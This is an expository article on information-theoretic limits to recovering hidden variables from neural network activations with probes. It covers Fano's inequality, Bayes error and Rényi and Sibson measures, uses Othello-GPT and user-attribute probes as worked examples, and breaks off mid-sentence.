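# Information-theoretic limits on recovering hidden variables from noisy views of neural network activations

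## What does it mean to recover a hidden variable from a network's activations?

A neural network computes its output in a series of steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer, combines them using weights set by training, and outputs a new list. The lists produced for a given input are the network's activations. Anyone with access to the network can record them exactly, but nobody assigned them meanings in advance, and much of interpretability research consists of working out what they represent.

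A common tool for recovering a hidden variable is a probe, a separate and usually small program that takes activations and guesses some fact about the input or its source, such as the part of speech of a word or the age of the person typing. If the guesses are good, researchers tend to say the network represents the fact. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon set out in 1948, limits how good any probe's guesses can be.

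Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe, which guesses a variable using only weighted sums of the activations. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that probing flourished over the next three years and produced a rich catalogue of what activations contain. They caution that researchers still have to consider what they can legitimately conclude from the presence of information in a network.

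### A board inside a list of moves

Othello is a two-player game on an 8×8 grid. Each move places one disc and flips every opposing disc that it traps between two of the mover's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from lists of moves alone. Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each tile where a player can place a disc. The model was not given the rules or a picture of the board. After training on 20 million random legal games, its first choice of next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% for the untrained network.

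For every move in a game, each of the network's eight layers holds a vector of 512 numbers. Li and colleagues tested whether these numbers contained the current position by training probes to guess, from the vector at the latest move, whether a given tile was empty, black or white. A linear probe did poorly, and a slightly larger nonlinear one did well.

In the general form described in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a probe is a function that maps the activations of one layer to a guess about the hidden variable. The experimenter fits the probe on inputs with known labels, without changing the network's weights, and then measures how often the guess is right. The score therefore depends on the probe and the labelled data as well as the network, and much of the dispute about probing comes from this dependence.

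### The chain from variable to guess

Write Z for the hidden variable, the quantity that the probe is after, and M for the number of values it can take. X is the input and A the activations. Y is the view, meaning whatever the observer gets of the activations: all of them, one layer, a few neurons, a rounded or noisy copy. Ẑ is the guess. Together they form a chain:

Z → X → A → Y → Ẑ

| Arrow | Reading an Othello board | Guessing a writer's age |
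|---|---|---|
| Z → X | The state of a tile goes together with a list of moves | A person of a certain age types a message |
| X → A | The network processes the moves | The network processes the message |
| A → Y | The observer takes the 512 numbers of one layer at the latest move | The observer takes one layer at the last word |
| Y → Ẑ | The probe answers "empty", "black" or "white" | The probe answers with an age band |

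Each arrow represents the assumption that an item depends on the earlier ones only through the one immediately before it. Once we know the message X, for example, learning the writer's age does not help us predict the activations. An arrow need not run from cause to effect. In Othello, the moves produce the board, so causation runs from X to Z, but the chain still holds. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023) note in their textbook *Information Theory* that such a chain, called a Markov chain, satisfies the same condition in both directions.

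The assumption can fail when X leaves out part of the network's input. For example, if a chatbot also receives a stored profile of its user, and X stands only for the latest message, the activations may contain information about the user's age that X lacks. X should therefore include everything the network receives. The probe must also work from Y alone, with no other source of information about the label.

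### Variables that the input fixes and variables that it only hints at

The moves of an Othello game determine the board completely. A short program can compute the board from them, as Li and colleagues point out, although the computation is not linear. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore sets the ceiling for this case, the best score anyone could reach from the full input, at exactly 1. The input contains all the information needed to determine the board, so any limit on a probe must come from what happens between X and Y.

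A writer's age, by contrast, cannot always be recovered from the activations. A 25-year-old and a 60-year-old can type the same question, word for word. If the network has no randomness of its own, it produces the same activations for both, so no probe can tell the two writers apart. This limit comes from the input, so it would apply even to a perfect network.

Garg measured a limit of this sort in a controlled setting. He trained small networks to pool the results of several studies into one estimate. To do this well, a network has to infer how much the true effect varies from study to study, using only the scatter of the results. Even the best possible predictor, given the whole input, explains only 76% of the variance in that quantity. This limit comes from the data rather than the network, and it fell to 40% when Garg changed the data so that the noise within each study dominated.

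Which kind a variable belongs to depends on the data as well as the concept. Garg also re-examined published probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of the chatbot Llama-2-Chat. Text from real users would only hint at these attributes. But the conversations used for the probes were role-played to reveal them, so a classifier that used only short sequences from the text did about as well as the probes. In that dataset, the input nearly determined the user's age.

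### Measuring what remains uncertain

Take four age bands and suppose that half of all writers are under 30, a quarter are between 30 and 44, an eighth between 45 and 59, and an eighth 60 or over. The entropy of Z measures the uncertainty of someone who knows these proportions and nothing else:

H(Z) = Σ P(z) log₂ 1/P(z) = 1.75 bits

Polyanskiy and Wu explain a distribution with these same proportions through a game of yes-or-no questions. Asking about the most common value first, then the next most common, and so on, takes 1.75 questions on average to find the value. Four equally common bands would take 2. In Li and colleagues' Othello data, guessing "empty" for a tile is right about 53% of the time. If black and white are equally common among the remaining cases, the tile's entropy is a little lower than in the game, at about 1.47 bits.

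Now let the observer have a view Y that shows only whether the writer is under 30. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, averaged over what the view may show:

H(Z|Y) = Σ P(y) H(Z|Y=y) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1.5 = 0.75 bits

Half the time, no uncertainty remains. The other half, three bands remain possible, with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼, which leaves 1.5 bits of uncertainty. H(Z|X) is zero when the input determines the variable and above zero when the input gives only partial information about it.

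Conditional entropy is an average over a population of inputs, so it does not measure how uncertain an observer will be about one particular conversation. A single observation can even increase uncertainty, as an example from Polyanskiy and Wu shows. In their example, Z is 1 if at least one of two fair coins lands heads, and 0 otherwise. Before any observation, Z is probably 1, and its entropy is 0.81 bits. If an observer learns that the first coin landed tails, Z is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and its entropy rises to 1 bit. If the first coin landed heads, Z must be 1, and its entropy is zero. The average over both outcomes is 0.5 bits, which is still lower than the original 0.81.

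Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty that the view provides:

I(Z;Y) = H(Z) − H(Z|Y) = 1.75 − 0.75 = 1 bit

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that probing should estimate how much information the activations contain about a property.

Most published probe results are accuracies, though, and not bits. The matching quantity is the Bayes error, the lowest error probability that any decoder can reach from a given view. The best decoder simply picks the most probable value of Z for each value of Y:

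Bayes error = 1 − Σ P(y) max P(z|y) = 1 − (½ × 1 + ½ × ½) = 0.25

With the view in the example, the best decoder is always right about writers under 30. It answers "30 to 44" for everyone else and is right half the time. Without the view, it would always answer "under 30" and be wrong half the time. Conditional entropy and Bayes error constrain each other, though neither determines the other. Fano's inequality uses H(Z|Y) to give a lower bound on the error of every decoder.

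The data-processing inequality ties these quantities to the chain. No step along it can add information about Z:

I(Z;Ẑ) ≤ I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;A) ≤ I(Z;X) ≤ H(Z)

The proof starts from the fact that A and Y together carry the same information about Z whichever is counted first, so I(Z;A) + I(Z;Y|A) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;A|Y), where I(Z;Y|A) is what Y adds about Z once A is known. The view Y comes from A alone, so this term is zero. The term I(Z;A|Y) cannot be negative. Hence I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;A), with equality when Y keeps all the information A carries about Z. In the age example, if a faulty instrument reports the wrong answer to "under 30?" one time in ten, mutual information drops from 1 bit to 0.53 and the Bayes error rises from 0.25 to 0.325, and no later processing of the report can reverse either change.

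Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so the inequality also applies from layer to layer, and the information about a label can only stay level or shrink with depth. Yet Alain and Bengio observed that classes become easier to separate linearly in deeper layers. Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023) explain in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that deeper layers may rearrange the information into a form that a linear probe can pick up, so the probe's score can rise while the information falls. The inequality covers a layer as a whole, but the probe for Othello-GPT, a transformer, reads only the vector at the latest move. Each layer mixes information from the vectors of earlier moves into that vector, so the inequality allows its information to grow with depth, and it may well do so.

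### One failed probe and all possible probes

Early probing papers often took low accuracy as a sign that the activations lacked the property in question. Belinkov collects examples, among them one that hedges at once: the property is absent, or at any rate absent in a useful form. The hedge was wise. When Li and colleagues' linear probes failed, they inferred that the network's board, if it had one, did not have a simple linear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was, and a linear probe could read the board. (Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, have since reported that seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, all learn the board layout.)

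At any given move number, each label in one set corresponds to exactly one label in the other. Entropy doesn't depend on what the values are called, so H(Z|Y) and the Bayes error are the same under both sets. The relabelling changed the linear probe's accuracy but not how recoverable the board was.

A probe's success is therefore stronger evidence about the Bayes error than its failure. A probe that errs 5% of the time on a large enough test shows that the Bayes error is at most about 5%, because a decoder that good exists. A probe that errs 40% of the time shows only that the Bayes error is 40% or less, so it could still be zero. The probe may have failed because it has the wrong shape, had too little training data, or was trained on poorly chosen labels. A lower bound on the Bayes error rules out all these explanations. In the age example, no decoder can achieve an error below 25%, even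 if it is larger than the network itself.

How much this matters for interpretability depends on whether "represents" means that the information is present in the activations, that a simple decoder can extract it, or that the network uses it. Belinkov stresses that probing alone does not show that the network uses the information. Li and colleagues tested for use separately. They altered the activations until the probe's output for one tile changed to a different disc, then checked whether the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. A limit on all decoders directly addresses only whether the information is present. If it shows that the information is missing from the activations, it rules out the other two meanings as well, but if it permits recovery, they remain open.

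Pimentel and colleagues use the data-processing inequality to show that, under an assumption they call very mild, the word vectors of language models such as BERT contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. If this holds for network activations generally, an observer who sees all the activations faces no information-theoretic limit on recovering a variable that the input determines. If the input only hints at the variable, the observer is limited by the information in the text, as a human reader would be. The mathematics is secure, but it is still unsettled when a limit on every decoder bears on a claim that a network represents something.

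## How does leftover uncertainty limit the accuracy of any decoder?

To compute the Bayes error exactly, an experimenter needs the probability of each value of Z given every possible value of the view Y. A view of 512 activations has far too many possible values for that. Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, note that researchers can rarely compute the minimum error directly, and that the best bounds on it come from information theory. One such bound, Fano's inequality, requires only the conditional entropy H(Z|Y) and the number M of values Z can take. Robert Fano derived it in the 1950s. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, call it the oldest tool for proving that no algorithm can reach a given goal, and arguably still the most versatile.

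### The proof

Suppose a decoder has guessed Z from Y, and someone who has seen the view wants to find the true value by asking questions. They can start by asking whether the guess is right. If it is, they are done. If not, they still have to find out which of the other M − 1 values is the true one. Fano's inequality adds up the most uncertainty that these two answers can contain:

H(Z|Y) ≤ h(ε) + ε log (M − 1)

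Here ε is the decoder's error probability, logarithms are to base 2, and h(ε) is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer that comes out "no" with probability ε:

h(ε) = ε log 1/ε + (1 − ε) log 1/(1 − ε)

The proof uses an error indicator E, which is 1 if the guess is wrong and 0 if it is right. The version below follows the same steps as Scarlett and Cevher's proof but conditions on the view instead of the guess.

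1. Anyone who knows Z and Y also knows the guess, and therefore knows E. Including E adds no uncertainty, so H(Z|Y) = H(Z,E|Y).
2. The uncertainty about the pair is the uncertainty about E plus whatever uncertainty about Z remains once E is known: H(Z,E|Y) = H(E|Y) + H(Z|E,Y).
3. Seeing the view cannot, on average, increase the uncertainty about E. Hence H(E|Y) ≤ H(E) = h(ε).
4. When E = 0, the guess is the true value and no uncertainty remains. When E = 1, at most M − 1 values remain possible, which leaves at most log (M − 1) bits. Errors occur with probability ε, so H(Z|E,Y) ≤ ε log (M − 1).

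These steps assume that the guess depends only on the view. A decoder that also uses independent random numbers cannot be more accurate than the best decoder that uses the view alone, so the limit applies to both.

The right-hand side of the inequality grows with ε until it reaches log M, at an error of 1 − 1/M. That is the error of someone guessing blindly among M equally likely values. A given amount of leftover uncertainty therefore implies a smallest possible error, although finding it takes a numerical search. A weaker form avoids the search. Since h(ε) is never more than 1 bit and log (M − 1) is less than log M,

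ε ≥ (H(Z|Y) − 1) / log M

If the topic Z of a text has 16 equally common values, then H(Z) = 4 bits, and a view Y that carries 2 bits about the topic leaves H(Z|Y) = 2 bits. Fano's inequality becomes 2 ≤ h(ε) + 3.91ε, so the error rate ε is at least about 0.29. No probe can correctly name the topic from this view more than about 71% of the time, compared with 6% for a blind guess. The weak form of the inequality gives a looser lower bound on ε of (2 − 1)/4 = 0.25.

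Scarlett and Cevher use the weak form to estimate how many yes-or-no observations it takes to identify one of M equally likely values. Since n such observations carry at most n bits, reaching an error of δ requires

n ≥ (1 − δ) log M − 1

If a view records only whether each neuron is on or off, this formula gives a minimum of 8 neurons for identifying one of 1,024 values with 10% error, but the true minimum is 10. Eight on-off neurons have only 256 different readings, and a decoder can give only one answer per reading, so it can be right about at most 256 of the 1,024 values. Its error is therefore at least 75%, compared with the 10% the formula allows.

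### Three views that carry the same information

Consider three different views of the 16 topics, each of which carries exactly 2 bits.

Suppose a noisy view gives the correct topic with probability 0.71 and otherwise gives one of the 15 wrong topics, picked at random. The best decoder outputs the topic it is given, so no decoder can have an error rate below 0.29, the Bayes error.

An intermittent view reveals the topic exactly for half of the texts and shows nothing for the rest. The leftover uncertainty is 0 bits for the first half and 4 bits for the second, or 2 bits on average. When the view is blank, a decoder has to guess among 16 topics and is wrong 15 times in 16. The Bayes error is therefore ½ × 15/16, or about 0.47.

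A coarse view sorts the topics into four fields of four topics each and shows only the field. This reveals two of the four bits that identify a topic. A decoder must then pick one of four equally likely topics, so the Bayes error is 0.75.

The difference arises because steps 3 and 4 of the proof replace an exact quantity with the largest value it could have. Step 2 is exact, and for the best decoder it divides the 2 bits as follows.

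| View | Bits of uncertainty about whether the guess is right | Bits of uncertainty about the topic once that is known | Bayes error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 0.87 | 1.13 | 0.29 |
| Intermittent | 0.17 | 1.83 | 0.47 |
| Coarse | 0.81 | 1.19 | 0.75 |

With the noisy view, errors come without warning, and a wrong guess leaves all 15 other topics equally likely. Each error therefore adds as much uncertainty as possible, so a few errors are enough to produce the 2 bits of leftover uncertainty. With the intermittent view, a blank reading indicates that the guess is probably wrong. Because there is little doubt about when errors occur, the same 2 bits allow more of them. With the coarse view, a wrong guess leaves only three candidates, and choosing among them involves 1.58 bits instead of 3.91, so errors can be even more frequent.

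Sason and Verdú state that Fano's inequality holds with equality exactly when, for every value of the view, the best guess has the same probability, 1 − ε, and the other M − 1 values share the remaining ε equally. The noisy view meets this condition. Activations would meet it only if the decoder were equally confident about every input and its mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong values. Topics and parts of speech rarely behave like this because some are much easier to confuse than others, so the Bayes error for real probes will usually be higher than Fano's minimum.

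Mutual information cannot distinguish the three views because it averages the logarithms of all the probabilities a decoder could assign, whereas accuracy depends only on the largest probability at each reading. Learning a text's field rules out 12 of the 16 topics, which provides 2 bits but raises the best accuracy only from 1/16 to 1/4. A third bit of the same kind would raise it to 1/2 and a fourth to 1, so most of the gain comes from the last two bits. In the intermittent view, by contrast, each additional bit gained by revealing the topic more often would add the same 23 percentage points. An experimenter who knows only that a layer carries 2 bits about the topic cannot tell which case applies.

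More detailed knowledge of the view can tighten the limit. Scarlett and Cevher give a conditional version of Fano's inequality, in which the experimenter splits the cases into groups, applies the inequality to each group and averages the results. If the groups are the blank and the informative readings of the intermittent view, the full form of the inequality gives a minimum error of 15/16 for the blank readings and 0 for the others, and the average is the exact Bayes error of 0.47. If the groups are the four fields of the coarse view, M drops to 4 within each group and the minimum error rises to the exact value of 0.75. This method requires the experimenter to measure the leftover uncertainty separately in every group. Rényi measures can also tighten the limit for some of these views.

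### How high the Bayes error can go

Two bits of leftover uncertainty also cap the Bayes error from above. Consider a reading at which the best guess has probability p. No other value is more probable than p, so each term log 1/P(z|y) in the entropy is at least log 1/p, and so is their average. Over all readings, the average of p is the best accuracy, 1 − ε. Because the function log 1/p curves upwards, its average is at least its value at the average p. Hence H(Z|Y) ≥ log 1/(1 − ε), or

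ε ≤ 1 − 2^(−H(Z|Y))

where ε is now the Bayes error. For 2 bits, the cap is 1 − ¼ = 0.75, which is exactly the Bayes error of the coarse view. That view is therefore the worst that 2 bits can do. Every error between 0.29 and 0.75 is possible too. A view that works like the noisy one for some texts and like the coarse one for others, and shows which is which, still leaves 2 bits, and its Bayes error lies between theirs.

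The same calculation for other amounts of information gives the following ranges for 16 equally common values.

| Bits the view carries | Bits left over | Lowest possible Bayes error | Highest possible Bayes error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The top row uses a different cap, because below 1 bit the formula above is not the tightest available. Sason and Verdú list another, which they credit to several groups, among them Hellman and Raviv:

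ε ≤ H(Z|Y) / 2

With half a bit of uncertainty left, this bound is 0.25, while the exponential formula gives 0.29. With 2 bits left, the bound is 1, so it sets no limit on the error.

Kovalevsky found the tightest cap on the error that depends on H(Z|Y) alone, and Tebbe and Dwyer, and Feder and Merhav, later derived it too. *A Tight Upper Bound on Mutual Information* (Hledík, Sokolowski and Tkačik, 2018) gives an explicit formula for it. When a view always leaves n equally likely values, the error is 1 − 1/n and the leftover uncertainty is log n bits. The curve that joins these points for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on with straight lines gives the least uncertainty compatible with each error. The line from n = 1 to n = 2 is Hellman and Raviv's bound. The curve agrees with the exponential formula at the plotted points, including the one for 2 bits, and gives a slightly lower cap between them.

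Equal probabilities produce the worst case because any unevenness adds uncertainty without adding errors. Hledík and colleagues prove this by replacing an uneven reading with several even ones. In the earlier age example, the reading "not under 30" left three bands with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼, giving 1.5 bits of uncertainty and an error of ½. Two readings can replace it. One occurs a quarter of the time and reveals that the writer is in the most common of the three bands. The other occurs three quarters of the time and leaves all three bands equally likely. The error is still ¾ × ⅔ = ½, and each band is as common as before, but the uncertainty drops to ¾ × 1.58, or 1.19 bits. A view that always leaves two equally likely values has the same error with only 1 bit of uncertainty.

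The overall error rate also doesn't show where the mistakes occur. Hledík and colleagues derived a tighter bound for cases where the experimenter has the best decoder's full confusion matrix, the table that shows how often each true value goes with each guess. In one of their examples, with five values, four of the possible guesses are never wrong, while the fifth makes up 60% of all guesses and is wrong two thirds of the time, so the total error is 40%. Kovalevsky's bound, which uses only the total error, gives a minimum of 0.8 bits of remaining uncertainty, while the bound based on the confusion matrix gives 0.95 bits. The tighter bound applies only to the best possible decoder, and a trained probe may not be one.

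### Few values and uneven values

Many probes answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence is true. With M = 2, a wrong guess leaves only one alternative, so log (M − 1) = 0 and Fano's inequality reduces to

h(ε) ≥ H(Z|Y)

If half a bit of uncertainty remains, the best decoder's error is at least 0.11 and, by the bound in the previous section, at most 0.25. Both values are possible for a question with two equally common answers. The error is 0.11 if the view gives the wrong answer 11% of the time, and 0.25 if it reveals the answer for half of the inputs and nothing for the others.

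The weak form gives no useful bound for a yes-or-no variable, because such a variable has at most 1 bit of entropy and H(Z|Y) − 1 is never positive. Scarlett and Cevher recommend the full inequality for this case. The weak form also fails for larger M whenever a view leaves no more than 1 bit of uncertainty, and for small M it is much looser than the full inequality even when it gives a positive bound. For example, an Othello tile has three states and roughly 1.47 bits of entropy, assuming that the two states other than "empty" are equally likely. For a view that carries no information about the tile, the weak form gives a minimum error of about 0.3. The full inequality gives 0.47, which is exactly the error rate of always answering "empty" under that assumption.

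A different problem arises when some values of Z are much more common than others. M counts every possible value, however rare, and Scarlett and Cevher warn that the term ε log (M − 1) can become too large for the bound to be useful when H(Z) is much smaller than log M. Suppose a variable has 1,024 possible values, but two equally common ones account for almost all cases. A view that reveals nothing leaves about 1 bit of uncertainty, and the Bayes error is about 0.5. The weak form of Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of about 0. The full form guarantees only that the error is at least 0.065, because it allows for a wrong guess leaving 1,023 equally likely alternatives.

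Polyanskiy and Wu prove a version that replaces M with P_max, the probability of the most common value:

I(Z;Y) ≥ (1 − ε) log 1/P_max − h(ε)

The proof compares real pairs of true values and guesses with shuffled pairs, in which each guess is matched with a value drawn independently of it. In the shuffled pairs, the guess is right at most a fraction P_max of the time. Mutual information measures how much the real pairs differ from the shuffled ones, and by the data-processing inequality, keeping only whether each guess is right cannot increase that difference. An accuracy far above P_max therefore requires a lot of mutual information. In the example with 1,024 values, this version raises the lower bound on error from 0.065 to 0.23.

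This inequality does not always give a tighter bound than Fano's original form. In the example with four age bands, the most common band has probability ½ and the view carries 1 bit, so the inequality holds for every ε and provides no limit. Fano's original form, with M = 4 and 0.75 bits left over, gives a lower bound of 0.13 on the error. Kovalevsky's upper bound is 0.375, and the actual Bayes error is 0.25. An experimenter can compute both lower bounds and keep the larger one.

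The remaining slack comes partly from summarising the distribution of Z in one number, M or P_max. In *On the interplay between conditional entropy and error probability*, Ho and Verdú point out that Fano's inequality is not necessarily tight once this distribution is fixed, and derive a tight replacement that uses the whole distribution. Hledík and colleagues report that Hu and Xing similarly tightened the upper bound on the Bayes error when Z has two values by taking its distribution into account.

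When an attribute is very rare, even a tight limit on accuracy has little practical value. If 1% of texts have the attribute, a decoder that always answers "no" is wrong 1% of the time but finds no cases. The Bayes error is therefore at most 1%, whatever the view contains. Researchers often use other scores in such cases, and *Beyond Fano's Inequality* derives upper and lower bounds on two of them from conditional entropy, again for two classes. One is the balanced error rate, which averages the error rates of the two classes so that both count equally. The other is the F-score, which combines the share of real cases that a decoder finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct.

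## How much do Rényi measures tighten the limit?

Fano's inequality gives the same minimum error for all three views that carry 2 bits about a text's topic, because H(Z|Y) depends on the probability of every topic given a reading, not just the most likely one. Alfréd Rényi generalised Shannon's entropy to a family with an adjustable order α. Higher orders give more weight to the largest probabilities. Order 1 gives Shannon's entropy, and at infinite order only the largest probability matters.

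### What raising the order does

Rényi's entropy of order α is

H_α(Z) = 1/(1 − α) log Σ P(z)^α

The formula is undefined at α = 1 but approaches H(Z) as α approaches 1. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 shrinks small ones by a larger factor than large ones. In the age example, the reading "not under 30" leaves three bands with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼. The likeliest band's share of the total rises from half to two thirds when the probabilities are squared, and to 99.8% when they are raised to the tenth power.

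Shannon's conditional entropy measures what a view leaves uncertain by averaging the entropy that remains after each reading. Sason and Verdú point out that the same average, taken with Rényi entropy, can exceed the entropy before the view. In the example with two coins, at least one lands heads with probability ¾, so the entropy of infinite order is log 4/3, or 0.415 bits. Seeing the first coin leaves either no uncertainty or 1 bit, equally often, so the average is 0.5 bits, as if seeing the coin made Z harder to guess.

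Suguru Arimoto avoided the problem by averaging before taking the logarithm. For each reading y, let

N_α(y) = (Σ P(z|y)^α)^(1/α)

For orders above 1, this number is 1 when the reading settles Z. Otherwise it lies between the largest probability and 1, and it falls towards the largest probability as α grows. The Arimoto-Rényi conditional entropy is

H_α(Z|Y) = α/(1 − α) log Σ P(y) N_α(y)

At order 1, the conditional Rényi entropy becomes H(Z|Y). At infinite order, it is H_∞(Z|Y) = log(1/(1 − ε)), where ε is the Bayes error and 1 − ε is the best achievable accuracy, equal to the largest posterior probability of Z averaged over observations. In the coin example, the first coin has 0.31 bits of mutual information with Z, but H_∞ stays at 0.415 bits after the observer sees it because the best guess is still right three times in four.

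Rényi entropy never increases as its order rises. In the age example, the entropy remaining given the view is 0.75 bits at order 1, 0.62 bits at order 2 and 0.415 bits at infinite order. The last value corresponds exactly to the Bayes error of 0.25.

### Fano's inequality at every order

The generalised inequality also needs a way to compare two distributions. Rényi divergence measures how far a distribution P is from a reference distribution Q:

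D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) log Σ P(z)^α Q(z)^(1−α)

At order 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average under P of log P(z)/Q(z). At infinite order, it is the logarithm of the largest ratio P(z)/Q(z). We write d_α(p‖q) for the divergence between two yes-or-no distributions with probabilities p and q of "yes".

Sason and Verdú prove that, for every positive order,

H_α(Z|Y) ≤ log M − d_α(ε ‖ 1 − 1/M)

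The divergence measures how far the best decoder's error is from 1 − 1/M, the error of blind guessing, and the further it is, the less uncertainty the view can have left. Written out, the right-hand side is

1/(1 − α) log [(1 − ε)^α + (M − 1)^(1−α) ε^α]

This bound is the Rényi entropy of a distribution that gives one value probability 1 − ε and divides the rest equally among the other M − 1 values. As α approaches 1, it becomes h(ε) + ε log(M − 1), the bound in Fano's inequality. As α goes to infinity, it becomes log(1/(1 − ε)), which equals H_∞(Z|Y), so the bound is exact.

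The usual proof of Fano's inequality splits the uncertainty into a sum of two parts, which doesn't work for Arimoto-Rényi entropies of orders other than 1. Sason and Verdú start from a single reading instead. For a given error at that reading, the entropy is greatest when all the wrong values are equally likely. For orders above 1, this puts a lower bound on N_α(y) that depends only on the reading's error. The bound curves upwards as a function of that error, so its average over all readings is at least its value at the average error, ε. Converting back to an entropy gives the inequality. For orders below 1, the bound curves downwards and the intermediate inequalities are reversed, but the final inequality is the same.

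For the intermittent view, which reveals one of 16 equally common topics half the time, the calculation at order 2 is short. When the view reveals the topic, N₂ = 1. When it is blank, all 16 topics have probability 1/16, so N₂ = √(16 × 1/256) = ¼. The average is 0.625, and H₂(Z|Y) = −2 log 0.625, or 1.36 bits. At this order the inequality has an explicit solution:

ε ≥ (1 − 1/M) (1 − √((M × 2^(−H₂(Z|Y)) − 1)/(M − 1)))

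Here M × 2^(−H₂(Z|Y)) = 16 × 0.625² = 6.25, so the error must be at least 0.9375 × (1 − √(5.25/15)), or 0.38, compared with 0.29 at order 1. At infinite order, the average of the largest probabilities is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1/16 = 0.531, and the bound equals the true error, 1 − 0.531 = 0.47.

Sason and Verdú also generalise Kovalevsky's upper bound on the Bayes error to every order. The two bounds give the following ranges for the three views.

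| Order | Noisy view | Intermittent view | Coarse view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.29 to 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.29 to 0.49 | 0.38 to 0.61 | 0.52 to 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.29 to 0.36 | 0.44 to 0.53 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| Infinite | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.75 |

For the noisy view, the lower bound is exact at every order, because the condition for equality is the same as in Fano's inequality, and the upper bound falls as the order rises. For the coarse view, the upper bound is exact from the start, and the lower bound improves as the order rises.

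The gain is smaller when Fano's inequality is already close to the Bayes error. In an example by Sason and Verdú with three values and three readings, the Bayes error is 0.467 and Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.40. The Rényi bound is 0.425 at order 2 and 0.464 at order 10, and at order 50 it matches the Bayes error to four decimal places.

### What the exact bound requires

The infinite-order bound is exact because H_∞(Z|Y) is the Bayes error in another form. Computing it requires the largest P(z|y) at every reading y, and averaging those probabilities already gives the best accuracy, so no inequality is needed. The finite orders have much the same problem, because the formula for N₂ requires all the probabilities P(z|y), and anyone who knows them can pick out the largest.

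Converting one order into another doesn't avoid this problem. Sakai and Iwata (2017), in *Sharp Bounds on Arimoto's Conditional Rényi Entropies Between Two Distinct Orders*, derive the tightest bounds on the entropy of one order given the entropy of another. An experimenter who knows only H(Z|Y) could use them to find a range for H_∞(Z|Y), but Fano's and Kovalevsky's bounds already give the same range.

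A Rényi bound is therefore useful when theory supplies the entropy, or a limit on it, without the full table of probabilities. For instance, a model of the noise may show how much the readings for two values of Z overlap. For a yes-or-no variable with equally common answers, Sason and Verdú recover a known bound from the entropy of order ½:

ε ≥ ½ (1 − √(1 − ρ²)), where ρ = Σ √(P(y|0) P(y|1))

The overlap ρ, called the Bhattacharyya coefficient, is 1 if the view has the same distribution for both answers and 0 if no reading can occur under both. It is easy to calculate when the view consists of several readings with independent noise and the answer fixes the signal behind each one, because the total overlap is then the product of the overlaps for each reading.

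A higher order doesn't give a tighter limit for every score. Some decoders return a shortlist, which counts as correct if it contains the true value. Sason and Verdú extend their inequality to lists of any fixed length. With the intermittent view, a list of four topics misses the true one 37.5% of the time, because a blank reading leaves 12 of the 16 topics off the list. Orders 1, 2 and infinity give a lower bound of zero on this error, while order ½ gives about 8%. Orders below 1 put more weight on unlikely values, and a shortlist's error depends on how many of those values remain.

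### A limit for attributes nobody has probed

The entropies so far describe one chosen variable. An experimenter who adds noise to a layer, or rounds its values, may know exactly how the view depends on the activations and have no idea how the activations depend on Z. Sibson mutual information applies to this case:

I_α(X,Y) = min over Q of D_α(P(x,y) ‖ P(x) Q(y))

Sibson's α-mutual information compares real pairs of input and view with pairs in which the view is independent of the input and follows a distribution Q, chosen to make the difference as small as possible. Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2024) note in *Sibson α-Mutual Information and its Variational Representations* that the literature has several rival ways to extend mutual information to Rényi orders and no consensus on the correct one. They argue for making Sibson's the standard.

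At order α = 1, I_α(X,Y) is ordinary mutual information. It never decreases as α rises, and its values for independent pairs add up. Unlike ordinary mutual information, it can change when X and Y are swapped, which is why the notation uses a comma. It obeys the data-processing inequality, so I_α(Z,Y) is at most I_α(A,Y) for any hidden variable Z. If Z has M equally likely values, then I_α(Z,Y) = log M − H_α(Z|Y).

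For any order above 1, the survey by Esposito and colleagues gives a simple limit on accuracy, where P_max is again the probability of the most common value of Z:

1 − ε ≤ (P_max × 2^(I_α(Z,Y)))^((α−1)/α)

The limit follows from a more general result in *Lower Bounds on the Bayesian Risk via Information Measures* (Esposito, Vandenbroucque and Gastpar, 2023). That result bounds the probability of any event among real pairs by its probability when the two members are independent, multiplied by a factor that grows with I_α. Here the event is a correct guess, which has probability at most P_max when the members are independent.

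The simple formula loses some accuracy at low orders. The survey uses an example with three fair yes-or-no values, each of which is wrong in the view 30% of the time. The best decoder gets all three right with probability 0.7³, or 0.343. At order 2, the simple formula gives a limit of 0.44, which is looser than the 0.405 from Fano's inequality, while Sason and Verdú's explicit solution gives 0.37. At infinite order, the simple formula gives exactly 0.343.

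Sibson mutual information of infinite order has its own name, maximal leakage, and a direct interpretation. Take any attribute U of the input, meaning anything that depends on the view only through X. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the view can multiply the chance of guessing such an attribute:

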